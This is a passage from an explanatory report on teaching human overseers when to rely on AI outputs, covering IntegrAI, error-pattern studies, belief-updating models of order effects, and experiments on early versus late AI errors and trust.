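IntegrAI starts with records of people doing the task alone and with the AI, before any onboarding. It converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images or texts close together. It then searches for a region, defined by a centre and a radius, where a single recommendation (use the AI or ignore it) would improve most on what people already do. Each region must be within size limits, contain mostly cases that call for the same choice, and offer a minimum gain. The system adds one region at a time until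 it reaches a set number or finds no more worth adding.

A language model then describes each region. It receives short captions of 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a summary that should separate them. The system looks for an outside case that seems to fit the summary and an inside case that doesn't, adds both to the examples, and has the language model try again. In one example, the first summary described highways at night in any weather. The system then found a busy city street at night that was outside the region, and after another round the summary specified a "clear and uncongested highway".

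Onboarding starts with a card that shows the AI's average accuracy, the average person's accuracy and the AI's accuracy on a few subgroups. In each lesson, the learner attempts a case and gets feedback, as before. She reads the description of the region, the recommendation, and how well people and the AI do there, instead of writing a rule. She can also browse other cases from the region. At the end, she reviews every lesson whose case she got wrong.

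Mozannar and colleagues tested IntegrAI on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. In the first task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs, with help from an object-detection model. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Some people also saw IntegrAI's recommendation next to each test case.

| Accuracy (%) | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
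|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |

On the traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy from 77.2 to 82.6 percent, which was statistically significant. It was also higher than people or the AI achieved alone. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Everyone in both trials saw the introductory card, so the exam result shows only that the lessons didn't improve on the card alone.

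The traffic-light result is encouraging, but it doesn't clearly show that people learned where to rely on the AI. Another group, which saw no descriptions, practised with feedback on examples from regions found by an older method and reached 80.4 percent. That is only 2.2 points below the full method, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Practice with feedback may also have made people better at spotting traffic lights in blurred images, which the 2021 model assumes can't happen.

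The descriptions give another reason for doubt. One of the ten regions covered city streets and highways "with typical traffic conditions and without severe weather conditions", and another covered them "with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage". It seems hard to tell from these descriptions which region a photograph belongs to.

IntegrAI also did poorly in a test where Mozannar and colleagues planted regions of known strengths and weaknesses in simulated data. The match between the regions it found and the planted ones scored 0.02 on the road images and 0.17 on the exam questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

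Both models that people worked with are now old. The object detector uses a design from 2015, and GPT-3.5 is several generations behind current language models. A designer today could reuse the method but would have to find the regions again for a newer model.

### Why the exam lessons seemed to fail

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated three possible explanations for the failure on exam questions. The AI's errors might have had no pattern to teach, the software might have failed to find the pattern, or accuracy might have been the wrong thing to measure.

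To look for patterns, they used two sets of questions that people had already labelled. One was the exam collection from the IntegrAI trial, with labels for subjects such as virology. The other contained 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled by skill. They judged each labelled group by two measures:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group

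If a group has high coverage, a lesson about it would address a large share of the AI's errors. A warning about the group would usually be worth heeding if its error ratio is also high. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the AI got at least a third of its answers wrong.

All five mathematics subjects in the exam collection were such groups for GPT-3.5, as were two of the health subjects, which accounted for 36.7 percent of the health errors. On the school problems, five skills qualified for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6 percent of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, one skill qualified and accounted for 11.2 percent. These figures exclude one skill on which accuracy was zero.

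Nearly nine-tenths of GPT-4o's counted errors, then, lay outside any group that met the threshold. If stronger models generally make fewer errors and scatter them more widely, lessons about regions will cover a smaller share of their errors. One comparison between two models can't establish that, and as Stringham and colleagues note, errors may follow patterns that the labels don't capture.

They then tested whether software could rediscover the groups they already knew about. A language model rated how well each generated description matched a known group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings were very close to a person's. The simplest method, which was to give GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common, did best in most tests. Its average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, while IntegrAI never averaged more than 3.25. When Stringham and colleagues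 checked descriptions by hand, those scoring 4 were usually detailed enough to teach, but those scoring 3 often left out something important. For example, IntegrAI's description for abstract algebra, "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", scored 3.

The scores reflect only how well each method recovered the known groups. A method's score would not drop if it also produced several false patterns, but those patterns would mislead an overseer who learned them.

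Finally, Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam study with a different measure. For each of 20 questions, 20 people said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied the same region descriptions that had made no difference in the IntegrAI trial and judged the questions again. Eighteen people improved, and the average gain was large compared with how much people varied.

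Because the descriptions were the same, their poor quality can't fully explain why team accuracy hadn't improved. Stringham and colleagues suggest that the measure was the problem. A person who has learned that GPT-3.5 is unreliable on global statistics may correctly decide not to trust it on a question about military spending but still not know the answer, so her better judgment of the AI doesn't make the team more accurate. People working alone got only 52.8 percent of the exam questions right, so there must have been many questions like this.

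The better measure depends on what happens after an overseer rejects an output. If she has to supply the answer herself, team accuracy is the fairer test. If she can send the case to a specialist or back for rework, predicting errors is valuable even when she couldn't have corrected them. The 2021 method assumes her choice doesn't matter when both she and the AI get a case wrong, so it would need a small change for this second kind of job.

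The "18 of 20" result is weaker evidence than it appears. The study had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without teaching. It recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends after most of the online workers in a pilot misunderstood the task or gave nonsensical reasons. According to the description of the test screen, participants scored a point for choosing the option the onboarding called for, so some of the gain may come from remembering the rules.

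Five of the 20 questions matched none of the lessons, and people did well on these if they recognised that. The score on these five rose from 0 to 63 percent, which alone would lift the overall average by about 16 points. The average gain was 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 for those with it. Recognising that no lesson applies is useful, but it is different from knowing when the AI will be wrong.

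The results by subject are more informative.

| Share of correct judgments about the AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named nearly all the subjects that improved and none of those that got worse. Stringham and colleagues suggest that people applied the lessons too widely, to subjects they didn't cover. For example, the lessons said that the AI was good at sociology, and people may have taken questions about moral scenarios to be sociology. Before teaching, they predicted 16 times that the AI would fail on such questions, and afterwards only three times. The imaginary pathologist made the same mistake with the lesson of slide 3.

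### How many regions, and how broad

None of these trials varied the number of regions to test how many a person can learn. The 2021 trial taught nine, and half the learners couldn't describe them accurately. IntegrAI taught ten regions for traffic lights and seven for exam questions. Stringham and colleagues argue that each extra pattern adds to the learner's burden, so it should be easier to teach people about a model with one important weakness than a model with five.

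The greedy method at least shows how much each extra region would add. In the simulation with small images, the first four examples added 5.3 points of accuracy and the next ten added 0.2. When gains flatten like this, a designer has good reason to stop early and spend the remaining time making sure people have learned the few lessons that matter.

Teaching a region is worthwhile only if it changes what the overseer does. Stringham and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, which suits a choice between using an AI and avoiding it, but they note that a lower one may be right where errors are dangerous. Overseers can often check more carefully instead of avoiding the AI. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the 200 unusual cases held 42 of the 50 errors. Their coverage is 84 percent, but their error ratio is only 42 ÷ 158, or 0.27. A designer using the 0.5 threshold would drop this region,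 even though checking those cases saved five times as much time as it took.

Choosing how broad a region to teach involves a similar tradeoff. A broad region covers more errors in one lesson but also includes more cases where the advice is wrong. For example, "complex problem solving" might describe most of a model's errors but also many of its successes. Advice about a narrow region is more accurate but may rarely apply. IntegrAI's consistency condition and size limits control this tradeoff in the data, but not what the learner concludes.

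People generalise from examples in ways that don't always match how AI systems behave. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) measured how seeing a model's answer to one question changes whether people expect it to succeed on others. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged where the models were strong. For example, someone who watches a model solve a hard problem may reasonably but wrongly trust it with an easy one.

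It therefore makes sense to test a description before teaching it. A designer could give a few people the description and a mixed set of cases, and ask them to pick out the cases it covers. If they can't, a better example won't make the lesson work. The set should include similar cases that call for the opposite choice, since people seem to get those wrong.

The mix of successes and failures among the examples also affects how willing people are to use an AI tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people a tool's attempts at drawing ten diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid small sums to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24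 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

People in this experiment clearly noticed how often the tool failed. The average bids can't show whether they also learned which diagrams to avoid, because someone who bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones could have the same average as someone who bid equally on all of them. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future experiments should vary how easy the pattern of errors is to learn.

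Any method that selects informative cases can mislead overseers about how often the system fails. A set of ten lessons might include five failures by a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time. Overseers who take the lessons as a fair sample will conclude that the system fails half the time and start rejecting good work. Designers can reduce this risk by stating the overall error rate and explaining that they chose the cases to illustrate particular weaknesses. Mozannar and colleagues warn of deliberate manipulation too, because anyone who faked the AI's answers during teaching could train workers to rely on it however they liked.

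### When the errors have no describable pattern

The 2021 trial used a simulated AI because the real one had too few clear weaknesses to teach. Mozannar and colleagues had first compared a leading question-answering model's accuracy across topics, passage lengths and types of question, and found only a few small regions of error. The model did noticeably worse than average in one cluster of cases, but they could see no theme in it. The trial therefore tested the teaching under unusually favourable conditions, with errors that followed simple topics and were consistent within each one.

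Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied two properties of the boundary between an AI's successes and failures. Parsimony is how simple the boundary is to describe, and stochasticity is how far errors on similar cases vary at random. Both affected people's mental models of the AI and how well people and the AI performed together. People more easily learn which cases a system gets wrong if the boundary is simple and the failures are consistent.

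When no pattern turns up, it may still be worth searching with a better method. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a newer approach that clusters a model's failures and compares those at the edge of each cluster with similar cases the model got right. A designer could also start by showing a strong language model the failures and asking what they share, given how well the simplest method did in the tests by Stringham and colleagues.

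Examples can also teach overseers what errors look like rather than where they occur. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into a taxonomy of error types. According to *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), the taxonomy has 17 categories, and a few of them account for a large share of the failures. The pattern is similar in narrower fields. In one set of programming problems, two error types made up 86 percent of failures.

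Knowing about an error type, such as a missing required element, can make an overseer's checks more likely to find an error, though it doesn't help her decide which outputs to suspect. Seventeen types are probably too many for a first session, but the most common few might be manageable.

A third possibility is to skip the lesson and have software flag doubtful cases as they arrive, since software can recognise a region that no one can describe. IntegrAI's recommendations worked roughly like this, although they came with descriptions. The results give little support for the idea. People who saw recommendations without lessons did somewhat better on traffic lights, but the difference was not significant. On exam questions, their accuracy fell from 75.0 to 69.8 percent, which may also have been due to chance, and they took about six seconds longer per question.

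If the errors are unpredictable and hard to spot, no choice of examples will help overseers tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and Schemmer and colleagues' advice for random errors applies. Onboarding can still give overseers an accurate error rate. Designers should not invent a region just to have something to teach, because overseers may apply it to cases where it makes their judgment worse.

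## How the order of cases can change a belief about reliability

After choosing the practice cases, a designer still has to put them in order. Suppose an overseer will see 20 outputs, 15 right and 5 wrong. The wrong ones could come first, last or scattered through the set. Whether the order matters depends on how she combines individual results into a belief about the system's reliability.

### A learner for whom order makes no difference

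One way to model this kind of learning is to treat the overseer's starting belief as though it came from cases she had already seen. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use this approach, the Beta-Binomial model, as a benchmark for what people believe about an AI. Let p be her starting estimate of the share of right outputs and n the number of imagined cases behind it. After c right outputs and f wrong ones, her estimate should be:

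(n × p + c) ÷ (n + c + f)

If she starts out thinking every level of reliability is equally likely (a uniform prior), this is equivalent to having already seen one right case and one wrong one. After the 20 practice cases, 15 of them right, her estimate is (1 + 15) ÷ (2 + 20) = 16/22, or 0.73. The formula uses only totals, so the order of the cases affects only her estimates along the way. Her estimate would be 0.94 after the 15 successes if they all came first, and 0.14 after the five failures if they came first.

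A larger n makes the learner's belief change more slowly. With ten imagined cases, half of them right, the same evidence gives 0.67 in any order. People do seem to learn slowly. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work with a simulated AI on three tasks, with ten cases in each, and told them after every case whether the AI had been right. People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but at about half the benchmark rate. A designer can't use slow learning of this sort to decide which cases to put first.

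The benchmark assumes that the error rate is fixed. If the vendor updates the system halfway through, the later cases are better evidence about the current version, and an overseer would be right to give them extra weight. The benchmark also tracks only one overall error rate. Changing an overseer's estimate of that rate makes her more or less suspicious of every output, so these order effects would shift her threshold for rejecting outputs without necessarily making her better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

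### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) is a well-known attempt to explain why order does affect people. In the model, a person holds a current belief and adjusts it as each piece of evidence arrives:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the evidence − reference point)

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) sets out the version for judging a single claim. The reference point is zero, and evidence runs from −1 (entirely against the claim) to +1 (entirely for it). The weight depends on the current belief. It is proportional to the belief itself when the evidence is negative, and to one minus the belief when the evidence is positive. If B is the belief that the system is reliable, and a and b are the person's sensitivities to bad and good news, then:

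after a failure: new B = B − a × B

after a success: new B = B + b × (1 − B)

*Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes a contrast effect in which the more strongly someone believes something, the more a piece of bad news lowers the belief and the less a piece of good news raises it.

Suppose the overseer starts the 20 practice cases with a belief of 0.5 and both sensitivities are 0.1. If the 15 successes come first, her belief rises to 0.90, and the five failures then lower it to 0.53. If the failures come first, her belief falls to 0.30, and the successes then raise it to 0.85. The cases are the same, but she ends with a lower opinion of the system when the successes come first, because the most recent cases have the most influence (a recency effect).

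The reason lies in how far each case moves the belief. With both sensitivities at 0.1, every result moves the belief a tenth of the way towards 1 or 0. Each new case therefore reduces the influence of all the earlier ones by a tenth, so after twenty cases the last counts about seven times as much as the first. The Beta learner also moves part of the way towards each new result, but her steps get smaller as her experience grows, which makes every case count equally in the end. The first case moves her a third of the way, the second a quarter and the twentieth only 1/22.

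*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* models people who watch coloured beads drawn from a hidden box and estimate which box it is. In the model, people who give too little weight to their previous estimate at each step show recency, meaning that later beads influence them more than earlier ones. Giving too much or too little weight to the new bead does not produce this effect.

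Spreading the failures out removes most of the problem in this example. The overseer with fixed steps ends at 0.68 if the failure comes last in each group of four cases, and at 0.75 if it comes first. Both are close to the benchmark of 0.73.

Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency, where later items have more influence, when evidence is mixed and people revise their judgment after each item. When people give a single judgment at the end, the model also predicts recency if the items are complex. If the items are few and simple, it predicts primacy, where earlier items have more influence, because people anchor on the early items and adjust once for the rest. In long series, Hogarth and Einhorn expected a drift towards primacy as people tire or stop attending. They expected order to make no difference when all the evidence points the same way and people judge step by step.

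The evidence for this model of belief updating is mixed. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found significant recency with conflicting evidence, and more of it when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The effect survived training meant to help people understand the task, so warning overseers about it may not be enough. But *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis, concluded that the results undermine key assumptions of the model. It suggests that order effects probably also depend on the volume of information, whether people have to recall it and whether they must account for their judgments. Studies of how people learn causes from examples also conflict. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* lists earlier experiments that found recency, primacy and no effect.

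### When attention declines

Primacy can come from the same kind of updating if people pay less and less attention as the cases go on. Suppose the overseer's belief moves a fifth of the way towards the first result, and each later step is a fifth smaller than the one before. By the twentieth case, her belief barely moves. Her steps shrink faster than the Beta learner's, so the early cases have the most influence on her final belief.

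| How far each case moves the belief | Successes first | Failures first |
|---|---|---|
| Beta learner (1/3, 1/4, … 1/22) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Fixed step (1/10 every time) | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Fading attention (1/5, shrinking by a fifth each time) | 0.80 | 0.45 |

A designer who wants a favourable first impression to last implicitly assumes that overseers fit the bottom row. If they are closer to the middle row, the same order will backfire.

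Beliefs about AI may change more at the start. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed data from their 240 participants and found that 67.3 percent of belief reports didn't change after feedback. Reports changed 36 or 37 percent of the time during the first three trials of a task and roughly 29 to 33 percent of the time after that. This modest decline isn't clear evidence of fading attention, because a good learner's updates should also shrink over time, and someone who rounds to the nearest five points will report no change once the updates are small enough.

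However, rounding can't explain everything. People whose reports never changed in all 30 trials had received feedback just as surprising as everyone else's. Their reports started and ended about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, while the others' ended about 21 points away. No ordering of cases would have changed this group's stated beliefs much.

### When early beliefs colour later evidence

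Early cases can also affect how people read later ones. In Asch's experiment, "impulsive" counted for or against a person depending on the words that came before it. Rabin and Schrag (1999) turned this idea into a model of confirmatory bias in *First Impressions Matter*. In the model, a person is deciding between two hypotheses. When evidence goes against the one she currently favours, she sometimes misreads it as support. She then updates correctly on what she thinks she saw.

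Suppose the overseer of the 20 cases thinks the system is either good (right on 75 percent of cases) or bad (right on 25 percent), and at first considers both equally likely. Fifteen successes and five failures should make her almost certain that it is good. But suppose she misreads evidence against her current belief 40 percent of the time. If the successes come first, she always ends up believing the system is good, because five failures can't cancel 15 successes even if she reads them all correctly. If the failures come first, she is convinced that the system is bad by the time the successes start, and she misreads some of them as failures. In about 53 percent of such runs, she still thinks the system is bad after all 20 cases.

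Rabin and Schrag showed that people with this bias are overconfident, and that the hypothesis they favour may even be more likely to be wrong than right. They can become nearly certain of a falsehood, and more evidence doesn't necessarily correct the error. An overseer whose attention fades learns little from later cases, whereas for an overseer with this bias, later cases can push her further in the wrong direction.

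People can misread a result only if it leaves some room for interpretation. In an experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018, *Learning and Confirmation Bias*) found that people used unclear signals about an adviser to confirm what they already believed. Almost two-thirds of the participants made choices that fitted this pattern. An overseer who learns the right answer after each practice case has less room to mistake a success for a failure than one who has to judge a long report herself.

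An overseer can still explain a result away. Adelman's paper on Patriot air defence officers, *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, describes research in which experienced personnel drew different conclusions from the same information when its order changed. They gave more weight to earlier information if they could explain away the most recent information (primacy), and more weight to the most recent if they couldn't (recency). Similarly, an overseer who has watched a tumour-cell detector succeed 15 times may blame a failure on a badly stained slide. This isn't always a bias. If the detector does fail mainly on badly stained slides, she has learned something about its reliability on those slides, and her belief about ordinary slides should hardly change.

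### When an overseer stops looking

Finally, primacy can occur even when an overseer updates her beliefs correctly. If she gives up on a system early, she stops seeing its results and so never gets the evidence that would change her mind.

Suppose the Beta learner abandons the system if her belief falls below 0.3. If the five failures come first, her belief falls to 0.33 after one and 0.25 after two, so she stops before seeing any of the 15 successes. If the successes come first, her belief never falls below its starting point of 0.5, and she sees all 20 cases. She updates correctly in both orders, but her final belief is 0.25 in the first and 0.73 in the second.

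This also makes the errors across a group lopsided. If people used a system that was right 75 percent of the time, with its successes and failures arriving at random, about 7 percent of them would hit an unlucky run and quit. They would go on underestimating the system, while those who started with a lucky run would keep using it and gradually correct their beliefs. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), a review of research on judgment, makes the general point that mistaken behaviour can persist when people are badly placed to learn from experience.

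Many overseers can't abandon a system, because reviewing its work is their job. They can still reject its outputs after a glance, which has the same effect as abandoning it if nobody later tells them which rejections were mistakes. They can also stop checking because they trust it too much, so a good first impression can persist uncorrected, as a bad one can. Suppose an overseer stops reading outputs closely once her belief about the system's reliability reaches 0.9. If the successes come first, this happens after eight cases. If only a close reading would reveal the remaining errors, she misses them all and her belief stays at 0.9.

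During practice, a designer can prevent this by requiring people to go through every case and showing them every answer, but that protection ends when real work starts. The belief people hold at the end of practice therefore matters, even if full feedback would eventually correct it.

Several of these processes may operate at once. *First Impression Bias* (2020), a study of financial analysts' forecasts, found that analysts gave more weight to their earliest and most recent experiences than to those in between. An experiment that finds a primacy or recency effect may only show which effect was stronger in that setting.

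### Trust models with separate weights for success and failure

Engineers who want robots to respond to people's trust have built models that predict trust ratings from a system's record. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, start from the Beta learner but let failures count more than successes. Each success adds an amount w_s to the positive side of a person's tally, and each failure adds w_f to the negative side. Predicted trust is the positive tally divided by the total. If the system has a constant reliability r, trust eventually settles at:

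r × w_s ÷ [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f]

If someone counts each failure 2.5 times as heavily as a success, their trust in a system that is right 90 percent of the time would settle at 0.78. Starting from a tally of one on each side, the 15 successes and five failures would bring their trust to 0.54.

They would end at 0.54 in either order, because the final prediction again depends only on the totals. In Guo and Yang's model, failures weigh more than successes, but early failures cannot weigh more than late ones, at least for the final rating.

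Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. To predict each person's ratings, the model used the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and then one rating in every ten. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The earlier models normally used other information as well, but Guo and Yang removed it so that all three relied on the drones' performance.

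This is a good fit, though it depends partly on the regular ratings. When the model received only one rating in 25, its error rose to 0.085. The model also fitted some people much better than others. Guo and Yang called one group "oscillators" because their trust swung widely, and another "disbelievers" because their trust stayed low. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of inferring their own participants' trust from the record of each interaction, but none could reliably identify the moments when it was very low or very high.

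Other trust models do imply an order effect. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses a linear rule to model the trust of people watching a robot clear a table. With fixed coefficients, a rule of that form gives recent events more influence, as the fixed steps above do. Trust in that study seemed to fall further after a failure when it had been higher beforehand. This doesn't clearly support the contrast effect, because Guo and Yang's model produces the same pattern without any order effect on the final rating. The two kinds of model differ in whether the steps shrink with experience. Guo and Yang report that most people's trust fluctuated early and then stabilised, which favours shrinking steps. They did not compare groups who saw the same cases in different orders, so their model's good fit is only indirect evidence that order doesn't matter.

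A further extension, *TIP* (2023), applies the same tallies to teams and adds the trust that people form from their teammates' reports. An overseer's colleagues may therefore have filled in part of her tally before her first practice case.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Fitting models to ratings probably won't show which process produced them. Biswas and colleagues compared 18 models on sequences of ten belief reports, including models of recency and of first impressions. When they simulated data from several models, their method identified the right one 60 percent of the time for the model of a person who never updates, and between 4 and 48 percent of the time for the others. An experiment that changes the conditions should be more informative.

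One such change is to lengthen the sequence. Suppose two groups see the 20 cases in opposite orders and then all work through the same 20 further cases. If people move their estimate a tenth of the way toward each new outcome, the gap between the groups shrinks from 0.33 to 0.04. If their attention fades as in the table, the gap starts at 0.35 and barely shrinks. With confirmatory bias, some people may never recover, though clear feedback should help them more than it helps people who have stopped paying attention. Most onboarding studies are short, so a recency effect at the end of practice could vanish within a day's work.

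Researchers can also vary when people give their judgment. Asking for a rating after every case should favour recency, partly because it makes people attend to each case. Asking once at the end should favour primacy if the cases are few and simple. An overseer's work is closer to rating every case, since she decides about each output as it arrives. A single trust rating at the end of practice could therefore show primacy even though her decisions to accept or reject outputs follow the latest results.

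Finally, an experiment can let half of the participants ignore the system whenever they like and require the rest to examine every output and learn whether it was right. If seeing failures first lowers later reliance only among those free to ignore the system, the likely cause is that they missed evidence about its later outputs. Continuing to show overseers the results of outputs they rejected or didn't check would then make the order of the first few cases matter much less.

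## What happens when overseers see strengths first or errors first

Experiments on the order of a system's successes and failures have produced conflicting results. Early errors damaged people's trust or reliance most in some experiments, while in others late errors did, or the order made little difference. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured and when.

### A search through cooking videos

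In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked 110 university students to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards." The students searched 30 cooking videos with a tool built on a real video-recognition model. They chose an action, an object and a location, and the tool separated the videos where the model had found that combination from the rest.

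Four rules depended on things the model recognised reliably, such as carrots, and another four on things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. Everyone worked through the same rules, but 57 students saw the model's strengths first and 53 saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind each answer and the model's confidence in what it had detected.

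The students who saw the model's weaknesses first gave fewer wrong answers about the rules. They also underestimated how accurately the model recognised the things it was good at, and they were less sure of those estimates. The groups' estimates of its accuracy on its weak points did not differ significantly.

Explanations did not reduce errors or remove the effect of order. They made students more confident when predicting which video frames the model would match to a search, but no more accurate. Students with explanations got 59.9 percent of these predictions right, and those without got 60.1 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

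Nourani and colleagues concluded that seeing strengths first made students over-rely on the tool, based on wrong answers and how much students said they had used the explanations. The conclusion may be right, but they did not report how often students accepted the tool's errors, and the number of searches per rule didn't depend on whether students saw strengths or errors first. Their comparison of explanation use also treated each student's ratings of three kinds of explanation as if they came from three different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

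The experiment is also hard to apply to onboarding because it had no separate test after the first impression. The count of wrong answers covered all the rules, including the ones that formed the impression. Students may have made most of their mistakes on the rules that exposed the model's weaknesses. If so, that could explain the whole difference, because the weaknesses-first students tackled those rules before they had any reason to trust the tool, while the others tackled them after a run of good results. In that case, a designer wouldn't know how either group would handle new cases the next day. The result is better evidence for a narrower warning, that people who have just watched a system do well may miss the errors that follow.

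### Insect labels and the people who could check them

Order may matter only to people who can spot the errors. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated classifier. Nineteen of the labels (47.5 percent) were right. About half the participants had at least a year of university coursework in entomology. The others, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about it.

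Some people in each group saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. They judged each label for themselves and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five images. People with training gave much lower trust ratings on average if they saw the errors first. The order made no significant difference to novices' ratings. Novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both orders, probably because they couldn't tell when a label was wrong.

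However, the average rating exaggerates the effect of order. The Beta learner, who gives every case equal weight, would end with an estimate of 0.48 in either order. But if she gave an estimate after every five images, her eight estimates would average 0.75 with the right labels first and 0.21 with the wrong labels first. The averages differ because they include estimates from before she had seen both kinds of label.

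Judgments made after all 40 images are more informative. Trained participants who had seen the classifier's correct labels first still gave higher estimates of its accuracy, which is a primacy effect. A trust questionnaire at the same point showed a weaker difference between the orders, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Trust also fell more readily than it rose. Of the 28 trained participants who saw the right labels first, 21 said their trust had dropped over the session. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only eight said their trust had risen, and 11 said they didn't trust the classifier at all. One person noticed that the classifier had improved, but found its earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

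That distrust seems reasonable, since the classifier got more than half the images wrong. Equally persistent distrust would be harmful with a system that is right 95 percent of the time, but its overseers would rarely see 21 errors in a row unless a designer arranged it.

Overseers usually know something about the work they check, so they probably resemble the trained participants more than the novices. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices might respond to the order of cases as the trained participants did if they could judge the errors correctly. Ground-truth feedback would let them do that, so it could make their beliefs more accurate but also more dependent on the order of the cases.

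### Good and bad sessions over a week

Most of these experiments last under an hour, but *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions spaced two days apart. In each session, people did two searches for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements, and they earned a small bonus for finding it. They could look through the houses themselves or press a button for a suggestion from the system, which they could submit straight away or after checking the house's details.

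In each of three sessions, the system's suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues assigned 24 to 26 people to each of the eight possible sequences. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire at the end of every session.

Averaged over the three sessions, people trusted the system more when their only good session came first than when it came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter. But trust did not differ significantly among the three sequences with two good sessions and one bad one, even though one of them started with the bad session.

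These averages have the same flaw as the insect ratings. If the Beta learner treats each session as one case, her three estimates average 0.52 when the only good session comes first and 0.33 when it comes last. With two good sessions, they average 0.67 when the bad session comes last and 0.48 when it comes first. Order changes the average by 0.19 in both cases, although it doesn't change her final belief. The difference between the sequences with one good session could therefore arise without first impressions having any special influence. Few people saw each sequence, so the lack of a difference between those with two good sessions is weak evidence against order effects.

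People's behavior in the third session is a better test, because by then they had different histories but faced the same kind of task. The table combines the groups that had the same first two sessions.

| First two sessions | Asked for a suggestion in the first search of session 3 | Submitted it when right | Submitted it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 48% | 70% | 13% |
| Bad, good | 65% | 63% | 6% |
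| Good, bad | 58% | 82% | 14% |
| Good, good | 75% | 86% | 11% |

The second column shows whether people asked for a suggestion before they could know if the system was having a good session. Those who had seen more good sessions asked more often. Among people who had seen one good and one bad session, those whose good session was more recent asked slightly more often, which is the opposite of what a lasting first impression would produce. But the difference is only 7 percentage points, and chance alone can produce much larger ones here. Of two groups that had each seen only two bad sessions, 33 percent of one asked for a suggestion, compared with 63 percent of the other.

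The last two columns cover both searches and include only people who had looked at the suggestion. These people rarely submitted a wrong house, whatever their history, and two good sessions did not make them noticeably easier to fool in the third. They could check a suggested house against a short list of requirements, so they didn't have to rely on their general opinion of the system.

Under-reliance, by contrast, took the form of not asking for suggestions. People who received bad suggestions throughout gradually stopped asking, and only 29 percent of them still asked in the last search. If the system had improved at that point, most of them would not have found out. Another 26 people, across all the sequences, never asked for a suggestion in any session.

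### A single error, early or late

With real systems, overseers more often meet one bad error in a run of good work than a whole session of failure. *When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments on how the timing of such an error affects reliance. A substantial error soon after people started using an algorithm caused a large and persistent drop in reliance, while an error after longer use had a smaller, temporary effect. But the timing made no significant difference when people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions.

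Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, found a milder version of the same pattern. In their study, 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases, judging each one before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

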